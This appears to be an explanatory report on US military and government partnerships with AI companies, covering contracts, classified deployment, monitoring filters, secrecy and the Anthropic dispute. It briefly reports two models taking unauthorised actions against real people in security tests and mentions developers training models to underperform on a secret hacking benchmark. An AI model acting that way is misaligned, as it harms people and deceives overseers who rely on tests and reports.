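# Government partnerships with AI companies: secrecy, divided responsibility and oversight

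## What governments and AI companies do together

In a partnership between a government and an AI company, the government uses AI that the company built and, in many cases, still hosts, updates and supports. Some of the most consequential partnerships involve armed forces and intelligence agencies, so they run on networks that the public cannot see.

The US military uses Claude, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) made by Anthropic. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) describe how the military gets access to Claude through the systems of Palantir, which sells software for combining and analysing data, and Amazon, which rents out computing. They also report that the military used Claude in its January 2026 attack on Venezuela, and the next month to analyse intelligence and identify targets for strikes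 on Iran.

This activity is hard to classify as public or private, because either label leaves out someone involved. The purpose and the decision to strike were public, and officers acted on the model's output. But the model was a commercial product that a company had trained, and it reached its military users through two more commercial products.

The department's rules for cloud computing, written by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), assume a mixture of this kind. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a unit that rents a finished application sets the policy for using it and leaves the security of the hardware, the operating system and the application to the provider. A written service agreement must record who does what, and the department remains responsible for protecting any data that it cannot release to the public.

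### The American agreements of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Department of Defense awarded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A month later, an announcement by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. The office intended these workflows for combat, intelligence and routine administration.

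A ceiling is a limit on spending, and the department initially committed far less. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's agreement began with just under $2 million. HigherGov, a site that compiles federal contract records, still showed about $2 million in an entry last modified in March 2026, by which time an amendment had moved the end date back a year and raised the value by one dollar. The site's records can be incomplete, so that figure is only a rough indication, but the four ceilings' $800 million total is still a poor guide to what the companies had earned.

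The companies also supply more than a copy of a program. OpenAI offers government customers its most capable models in secure environments, custom models for national security on a limited basis, hands-on support, and advance notice of what it plans next. This is much like a managed service, in which the supplier continues to run, update and support a system that the customer uses.

In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to all its soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and unclassified work. The department reported that within five months more than 1.3 million people had used the portal and entered tens of millions of prompts. That is roughly 15 to 70 prompts per person, which suggests that many of them tried it without coming to depend on it.

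On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, announced agreements to put companies' AI products on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) listed seven companies that morning (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection) and an eighth, Oracle, later that day. The official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", a loose description because some are there mainly to supply computing. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CNBC that it had wanted makers of proprietary models, makers of open models and infrastructure firms because relying on any single partner was irresponsible. Anthropic, the first AI company to deploy its models on the department's classified systems, was not included after a dispute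 over limits on military use.

The release allows "lawful operational use" but does not specify prices, the form of contract or particular tasks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* said it was unclear how the department would use the tools and when they would become available. Some of the use may be routine. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, pointed out in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* that much of the department's work consists of forms, briefing papers and talking points. But the release also says the tools will help with decisions in "complex operational environments", and outsiders cannot tell how much of the work is of each kind.

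### Classified networks, Impact Levels and integrators

The United States classifies information at three main levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to the damage that disclosure could do. Only people with both a security clearance and a need to know may see it. A classified programme is government work whose details, and sometimes whose existence, are kept from everyone else.

The Department of Defense uses a separate scale, the Impact Levels, to sort data and the clouds that may hold it. GenAI.mil started at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified information. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information up to Secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, an IL6 cloud must run on dedicated equipment in approved facilities, physically separate from customers outside the federal government, and must connect only to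 the military's secret network. Microsoft sells such a cloud, Azure Government Secret, and US citizens with security clearances operate it. A model "on a classified network" may therefore run on a company's machines, maintained by the company's staff.

The public can look up what Impact Level 6 requires of a company, but has to rely largely on journalists' descriptions for Impact Level 7. DefenseScoop describes IL7 as the most stringent level, for top secret and other highly sensitive information. DISA's public guide stops at Secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. An early edition of the cloud rules had a section on services above Level 6, but its editors removed it to avoid confusion, according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

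Governments often get AI models through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into a system for government users. Palantir is the leading American example. Its Maven Smart System combines the military's many sources of data and adds AI tools for analyzing them; the Army has used it to visualize the battlefield and choose potential targets. Toh and Ayoub note that in 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. When a model reaches the military this way, its developer may be supplying the integrator rather than the military directly.

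### Other transaction agreements

DefenseScoop identified OpenAI's 2025 award as a prototype other transaction agreement, and Toh and Ayoub describe all four 2025 awards the same way. The name dates from 1958, when Congress, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, allowed the new space agency, NASA, to enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other transactions". Congress gave the Department of Defense a version of the power in 1989, at first for research, and later extended it to prototypes and to the production that follows a successful prototype.

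An other transaction agreement is a binding contract that is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Officials and the company negotiate the terms from scratch, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The table lists the main exemptions, drawing on two Congressional Research Service publications, *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) and *Defense Primer* (2024).

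| Ordinary rule | What it does in a standard contract | Position under an other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in Contracting Act | Requires agencies to open purchases to competition | Does not apply, though agencies must still hold competitions for prototypes as far as practicable |
| Truth in Negotiations Act | Makes contractors certify their cost and pricing data on large contracts that lack price competition | Does not apply |
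| Cost Accounting Standards | Prescribe how contractors measure and assign costs | Do not apply |
| Contract Disputes Act | Lays down a procedure for disputes between contractor and government | Does not apply; the parties write their own terms |
| Bayh-Dole Act | Gives the government certain rights in inventions that it helped to pay for | Does not apply; the parties negotiate the rights |
| Bid protests at GAO | Let a losing bidder challenge an award | GAO mostly confines itself to whether the agency was entitled to use this form at all |

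Some laws still apply to these agreements, including the Trade Secrets Act, parts of the Freedom of Information Act and the rules on procurement ethics. With some exceptions, agreements with government payments above $5 million must include a clause that lets GAO examine the records. For a prototype project above $500 million, senior officials must certify in writing that the work is essential to national security and must inform Congress. Each of the four AI awards was well below $500 million.

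The money the department legally committed under these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in the 2016 fiscal year to over $18 billion in 2024. Frontier AI did not cause the rise, since the total had already reached nearly $17 billion in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The 2021 total included $3.4 billion of Army spending on the response to Covid-19. The total fell to about $12 billion the next year and then climbed again. The department was therefore already using this form of contract on a large scale when the AI companies received theirs in 2025, and its leaders had just given it preference. In March of that year the Secretary of Defense made it the default for a main route of software buying, and in April a presidential order favoured it for defence purchases in general.

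One argument for these agreements is that ordinary procurement law drives good suppliers away. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. These decision-makers found the department an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and preferred agreements that they could negotiate quickly and revise as the work went on. This is good evidence of what firms like, but it doesn't show what the public gives up in return. The argument also applies better to start-ups than to large companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had already shared a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022 when they signed in May 2026. A prototype agreement usually requires a "nontraditional" contractor, shared costs or special approval, but a firm of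 any size counts as nontraditional if it has not recently held a defence contract subject to the full cost accounting standards. GAO's list of nontraditional contractors includes Microsoft, with $1.7 billion in obligations over four years.

Critics of other transaction agreements can overstate their case too. An AI company might also have avoided the duty to certify prices under a standard contract, because Congress has cut back that duty so far that most defence contracts now escape it, and separate exemptions cover commercial products and nontraditional contractors. It is easier to show that the agreements make spending and results harder to track. GAO's *Governmentwide Contracting* (2025) notes that the data on federal contract obligations exclude these agreements, so anyone who adds up contract spending from those data misses $18.4 billion for 2024 alone. The Department of Defense could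 not tell GAO how many of its prototypes had led to production. Of 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined, ten planned to move to standard contracts once production began. Officials said standard contracts gave them a better view of the contractor's costs and lowered the risk of paying too much.

### What accountability means

GAO has warned that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability more strictly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

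The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of a penalty belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because without that possibility an actor only supplies information and is not held to account. But he prefers the broader word "consequences", which covers a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation as well as a fine. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office usually cannot force an agency to change, but it can report to a parliament that can.

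Transparency may give a forum the information it needs, but it does not oblige anyone to answer. The May 2026 release is on a public website. When DefenseScoop asked for more information the day it came out, the department's spokespeople did not respond, and nothing happened as a result. Control is power over what someone does, and much of it is exercised in advance through orders, money and rules. The Secretary of Defense controlled the department's software buyers when he told them in March 2025 which kind of agreement to use by default. Accountability would begin when one of those buyers had to explain a particular agreement to a committee or an inspector who could act on a bad answer.

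On this definition, three questions about any partnership need separate answers: who runs the system, who can know this, and who can be held accountable for it. The use of Claude in the strikes on Iran shows how much the answers can differ. Several organisations helped run the system, which creates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, because an outsider cannot easily work out who contributed what. Finding out requires access to the network, the contracts between the companies, or both. An inspector with the right clearance might learn exactly which company changed the model and which officer relied on it, but have no power to do more than write a report. A court with the power to order a remedy, meanwhile, might never see the evidence.

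## Who runs a system: owner, host, operator and user

Running an AI system involves at least six powers, and different organisations can hold them:

- owning the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers
- hosting the model, which means keeping the weights on one's own machines and supplying the computing
- changing the model, or the filters that flag or block some requests and answers
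- seeing what users type in and what the model returns
- stopping the service
- acting on the result, for example by passing a summary to a commander or ordering a strike

The operator is whoever maintains and adjusts the system from day to day. The user sends it requests and acts on the answers.

An organisation may formally hold one of these powers but be unable to exercise it. Anthropic's position is unusually well documented because its dispute with the Department of Defense went to court and the company had to describe its access. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into the deployed model and could not directly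 see how the department used it. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic's usage policy banned certain uses, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

A reporter later asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. His answer is consistent with the access the court described.

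Anthropic kept some power to change the model, but others decided whether to install its changes. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, that the company could provide updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved them. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department could also test a model before deploying it. But a developer also influences a model before anyone deploys it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic had built in these limits beforehand, so nobody there needed to intervene. The agency then needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem.

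A company can shape what a system does even if it cannot access the system once it is running, and courts have disagreed about how much this influence matters. The department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work, and had at first argued that the company could access its deployed models. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and a judge in California struck the label down in August 2026. The next month a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label under a different law, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk.

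### Managed services, licences, weights and laboratories

In a managed service, the supplier owns the weights, hosts the model or arranges for another firm to host it, and can change or stop the service. The customer sends requests and acts on the answers but never receives a copy of the model. Who can see the requests depends on the contract and the technical design. The public version of ChatGPT fits this description closely. Claude Gov fit it less closely because, although Anthropic supplied updates and support, its partners provided the platforms and the government could refuse an update.

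Under a software licence, the supplier keeps ownership and lets the customer run a copy on the customer's own machines. The supplier then usually cannot monitor how the program is used. Microsoft (2025), in a statement about its work for Israel, said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. The supplier can decline to renew a licence, but the copy may keep working unless the program has to check in with the supplier.

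A government can also obtain a model's weights, either by downloading an open model or by buying a copy without restrictions. It can then host the model, retrain it, monitor its use and switch it off without anyone's permission. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this gives a state the firmest control, because it cannot lose the model through a supplier's policy, bankruptcy or shortage of cleared staff. This is convincing when it comes to stopping the service, but less so when it comes to changing the model. Retraining takes computing power and specialists that a military unit may not have, and a copy that nobody improves soon falls behind newer models. Grogan also notes that most of the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came from China, which makes them an awkward choice for the US military.

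A government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory divides the powers differently again. The standard example is Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. The US government owns the site and its equipment, and the Department of Energy sets the programme, pays for it and keeps its own officials on site. A private contractor employs the scientists and manages the daily work. When the department changed contractors in 2018, a partnership called Triad National Security took over, and the laboratory and most of its staff remained. The government still depends on people it does not employ for much of the expertise, but it can replace the firm that manages them without losing the laboratory.

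Claude belonged to Anthropic, so the Department of Defense could not replace the company in that way and had to move its work to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September, more than six months after the break. Palantir's Maven had switched months earlier.

### One request, several companies

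Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters wants a summary of the week's reports on a foreign port. The analyst types a request into an integrator's interface. The interface adds reports from a government database and sends everything to a developer's model, which runs in a third firm's cloud. The developer also has an embedded engineer, a company employee who works inside a government unit to set up or help run the company's system. This engineer adjusts the instructions that go with every request.

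The example is invented, but the military got access to Claude through a similar chain of firms. The table shows one plausible division of powers, which could differ under another contract.

| Layer | Who owns it | Who can change it | Who can see requests and answers | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Integrator | Integrator, once the unit approves an update | The unit, and the integrator's cleared support staff when they investigate a fault | Integrator or unit |
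| Model and filters | Developer | Developer writes new versions; the unit and the cloud firm decide whether to install them | The unit; the developer's head office cannot | Unit or cloud firm; the developer can only end the contract |
| Cloud | Cloud firm | Cloud firm, within the government's security rules | The unit; the cloud firm sees how much storage and computing it uses, but may not read the content | Cloud firm or unit |
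| Setup (instructions, data connections, settings) | The unit | Embedded engineer and the unit's administrators | The unit's administrators, and the engineer during tests and repairs | The unit |
| Use of the summary | The unit | The analyst, who can correct it or throw it away | Analyst and commander | Commander |

Suppose the summaries stop mentioning one of the port's terminals. A new version of the model may be leaving out more detail, a filter may be removing a word, the engineer may have shortened the instructions, or the link to one database may have failed. The developer can test the model in its own offices, but not on the classified reports that went missing. The cloud firm can confirm that its machines worked. The engineer is well placed to find the cause, but may have introduced the problem. Only the unit can make all of them compare their records, and this helps only if someone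 kept the records and the analyst noticed the omission.

Some of the answers change if the same system runs on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The developer and the integrator can no longer send updates remotely, so someone has to carry a checked copy into the building. The cloud firm needs its own staff inside the facility because it cannot monitor the machines or switch them off remotely. If the developer ends the contract, the installed model keeps working but slowly goes out of date. Ownership and the commander's power to act on the summary do not change.

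The air gap also makes the embedded engineer more important. The engineer may be the developer's only way to learn how the model behaves in use, but secrecy rules may forbid the engineer from sharing that information. The air gap therefore shifts power from remote staff to the people on site. If those people are company employees, the government gains less independence from the company than the air gap suggests.

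If the network keeps a connection that lets the developer run its own filters in the cloud, the developer regains some view of the requests and can adjust the filters itself. OpenAI has described an arrangement much like this.

### OpenAI's classified deployment

On 28 February 2026, the day after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War*, an account of its deal to put models on the department's classified systems. According to this account, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer), and runs its own "safety stack", the filters and other protections around a model. It also runs and updates classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as acceptable and suspect, to check for itself whether the department keeps to the limits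 OpenAI has announced. Its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances and remain "in the loop", and it can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

If the system works as OpenAI describes, OpenAI has more power over it than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI makes this comparison itself, saying that other laboratories had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its policy technically gives the comparison some support. But such power would make the department's position puzzling, because a few days earlier Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. A supplier that runs its own filters within the system could have something close to a veto over individual requests, but only if the filters can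 block requests as well as record them. OpenAI's account does not specify whether its filters can do this.

The word "cloud" also does not specify whose cloud it is. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that when the parties signed, OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. In mid-March OpenAI announced a contract to sell its models through Amazon for classified and unclassified work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026). So the filters had only been planned, at least on Amazon's cloud, when OpenAI published its account. OpenAI's control over the filters there also depends on Amazon's machines and on what the department allows OpenAI to install.

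OpenAI argues that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a weapon that must keep working after losing its radio link. But a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon elsewhere. Cloud hosting makes this slower and easier to interrupt, but preventing it would depend on the contract and the filters.

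The filters are also limited because the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose. A request to sort a list of phone locations can look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans. On 2 March OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks how this exclusion would work in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or if an agency asked another part of the department to run a task for it. To enforce the exclusion, OpenAI would have to know who had asked for the work as well as who typed the request.

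Cleared staff might be able to find that out. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. An amended OpenAI agreement dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace.

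OpenAI publicly presents its cleared staff partly as a safeguard, but under this clause, engineers help the military use the product. One person could do both jobs, but the two roles conflict because an engineer who spends months making a system useful to a command at war will have reasons not to report that command's requests. OpenAI also promises separate safety researchers, who might be freer to object, depending on where they work, what they can read and whom they may tell.

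The amended agreement has a section headed "System Oversight" that might answer some of this, but the government blacked out the whole section. Outsiders cannot tell whether it lets OpenAI check on the department, lets the department check on OpenAI, or does something else. The released Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one. Two other documents indicate that the department asked OpenAI to make its model refuse fewer military requests. The department and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term. Even as drafts, they suggest that the department wanted a say in how the model behaves as well as access to it.

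The Intercept's documents also show that a company can learn a lot about military work without reading anyone's prompts. Under the 2025 agreements, all four AI companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and in return they would comment on the department's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy staff would join its tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. In these roles, a company helps shape what the military will want from the company's next model, an influence that none of the six powers fully covers.

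### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. In August 2025 +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. In it, Israeli intelligence sources said the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate, customised area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and had used them to plan air strikes in Gaza. According to leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

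Microsoft was the host, and the unit decided what to store and what to do with it. Microsoft said it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. When it investigated, neither the company nor its outside lawyers, Covington & Burling, opened the customer's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, Microsoft's president (Smith, 2025) explained that the company had promised to protect its customers' privacy. Microsoft might also have been technically unable to read the files, for instance if the unit had encrypted them, but Smith did not claim this.

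The lawyers relied on Microsoft's own business records instead, which supported parts of the reporting. They contained evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud and AI subscriptions. A host can know how much a customer stores, in which country, and which tools it uses without opening the customer's files. But Microsoft found this evidence only after journalists had told it what to look for. A review it published in May had found no breach of its terms, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

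Some people at Microsoft may have known more than the company did. A leaked internal document described daily contact between Microsoft engineers and the unit. An intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but could easily have guessed from the need to store so many audio files. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft later investigated whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, does not address this question, but the company did promise to review how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries.

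An employee with a security clearance may learn things that the law forbids them to tell a manager. A company's staff can then know what a customer is doing while its executives truthfully deny knowing. OpenAI's cleared engineers could end up in the same position, and they would be a poor check on the department if they could not report what they saw to anyone at OpenAI with the power to act.

Stopping the service may not have stopped the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted, according to Guardian reporting that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud. The Israeli army and Amazon did not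 respond to the Guardian's questions. Many of the ministry's other agreements with Microsoft continued, including its licences for Office and Windows.

After the August article appeared, the army also said that Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data. That statement is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's records of the ministry's Azure storage.

### When command is enough

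Todd Blanche, the acting US attorney general, has said that military authority and "operational control" belong to the president and the department, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He is right about authority, and Anthropic did not dispute it. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The government can have this authority without owning its suppliers, just as an army controls its trucks without owning the factory. But having authority over a system does not necessarily mean running it, so the division into six powers may describe the government's role as well as its suppliers'.

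The authority to give an order does not guarantee that a system will carry it out as intended. That authority is enough to control the system when the people in charge can check the results without the supplier's help, nobody can change the system unnoticed between checking and use, and there is time to reject a bad result or use something else. An army's trucks generally meet these conditions. So does a model that translates foreign newspapers, provided a linguist checks samples and the unit decides when to install a new version. The government can then control the translation work without having the model's weights or being able to explain how the model produces a sentence.

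The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. One intelligence source told +972 and Local Call that personnel often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army disputes this and says its systems help analysts without replacing their judgement. If the source's account is accurate, the army had full authority over the system but little control over individual results, because reviewers had no time to find mistakes, a problem that owning the weights would not have solved.

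The US department was in a stronger position with Claude. It could test each version and refuse updates, and Anthropic could not see how the department used the model. Day to day, this gave the department much more control than Anthropic had. But tests reveal only the faults they trigger, so the department still had to trust how Anthropic had trained the model, and for months it could not do without Claude.

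Replacing Anthropic with OpenAI does not remove the need for that trust. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the department has gone from a supplier that could not access or change the deployed system without permission to one that keeps full discretion over its safety filters. The department's main protection is that it now uses several companies' models, which makes it easier to drop any one but gives it more models to test.

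## Official secrets and trade secrets

A government and its AI supplier can each keep outsiders from learning how a system works, but under different laws. The government classifies information, while the company relies on trade secrecy, the legal protection for information that a business keeps confidential for commercial reasons. Outsiders also lack access to much information that is neither classified nor a trade secret, because nobody has published it.

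### Classified, confidential or just unpublished

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets the rules for classification. Only the president, the vice president, the heads of certain agencies and officials to whom they delegate the power can classify information for the first time. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as military plans, intelligence activities or the weak points of systems that matter to national security. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) confirmed that an agency may refuse requests for information that meets these conditions.

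The 2009 order also requires officials who classify information to set a date or event that ends the secrecy, usually within 25 years, though some exceptions run much longer. It bars them from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition.

A company does not need permission to have a trade secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. The weights of a closed frontier model are an obvious example, and the training data or the settings of a filter may also qualify. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it, but not a rival who works it out independently. A separate criminal statute forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets they learn at work, unless the law authorises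 the disclosure.

Most government documents fall into neither category. The law requires agencies to publish some things, such as general rules that bind the public, but officials can usually keep the rest unpublished until somebody makes a legal request. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, to pause its public reports on models. They did not need to classify anything to do this. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, chose to publish an awkward result in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in the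 institute's cybersecurity tests.

| | Classification | Trade secrecy | Non-publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can impose it | Officials with the authority to classify | The company that owns the information | Any agency that holds the information |
| On what ground | Damage to national security that the official can describe | Commercial value, plus reasonable steps to keep the secret | None, until a statute or a legal request calls for release |
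| Against whom | Everyone without clearance and a need to know, including most of the supplier's staff | Competitors, the public and often the customer | Anyone whom officials choose not to tell |
| For how long | Until a set date or event, usually within 25 years | As long as the information stays secret | Until officials change their minds or a court orders release |

### Executive Order 14409

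President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers unreleased frontier models in its third section, which treats two pieces of work differently.

One is a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good a model is at hacking. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials. Developers and researchers receive the assessments only "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is also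 classified.

The other is a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. A developer can use it to ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The order does not classify this framework, and it bars reading the section as authority for a compulsory licence.

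There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. Some questions may also rely on unrepaired software flaws that the NSA knows about. But the secrecy also prevents the developer from checking the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a company cannot refuse the label, although it can decline to hand over a model. If the NSA mislabels a model, the developer may not learn enough to object.

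The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later the White House confirmed this but would not say what was in the framework. An official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that the administration had no plan to publish the framework, and that the order did not require it to. The White House declined to comment.

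At that point, officials were relying on the right not to publish the framework, and they shared it selectively. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the finished version with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that officials told the companies they planned a public event to promote the framework, although its text was not public.

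Some of the contents leaked. According to Nolan's sources and the reports she cites, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither condition clearly. Companies are supposed to submit models that are almost ready to launch. During the review, a model stays in a high-security environment that logs in detail who uses it, and the developer's own employees may have only limited access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

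### What the companies object to

Firms that were not part of the discussions complained that they could not judge whether to volunteer for a review whose terms they had not seen. Companies that work with open weights did not know if they could submit a model. Some thought exclusion might help them because they would face fewer obstacles, while others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with an apparent government seal of approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wanted the framework's text published.

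These critics want different policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter federal rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and objected that only the companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, feared that private negotiation would produce something more arbitrary and burdensome. If the text were published, both sides could argue about its provisions, though they would still disagree.

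The most detailed complaint is *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), by the head of Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds software for litigators on top of frontier models. Rothrock describes losing access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June, in the middle of development work. The Commerce Department had given Anthropic ninety minutes to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Access returned after eighteen days. Press reports said some "trusted partners" got Mythos 5 back early. Rothrock never learned why, or what the criteria for the suspension were.

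Rothrock finds it hard to plan. Each model that Legion adopts needs its own prompts and tests, and switching takes weeks. He has to decide whether to move engineers from the product to a backup system, and whether it is safe to rely on developers in Canada when the June directive did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. He does not oppose careful review, and writes that a business can cope with strict rules if it can read them.

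Rothrock had sued over the suspension and wrote this statement to support another lawsuit, so he is not a neutral witness. The argument also has a gap, since the framework may not cover when the government will suspend a model. The June suspension relied on export controls and came before the framework was complete. Still, a company could at least learn from the text whether a completed review offers any protection against a sudden ban.

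*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, goes further and argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. It notes that two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. This sequence is consistent with OpenAI agreeing in order to avoid similar action, but it may also have agreed because it shared the government's concerns. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right without knowing the criteria or what officials asked for.

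### What the government has released since August

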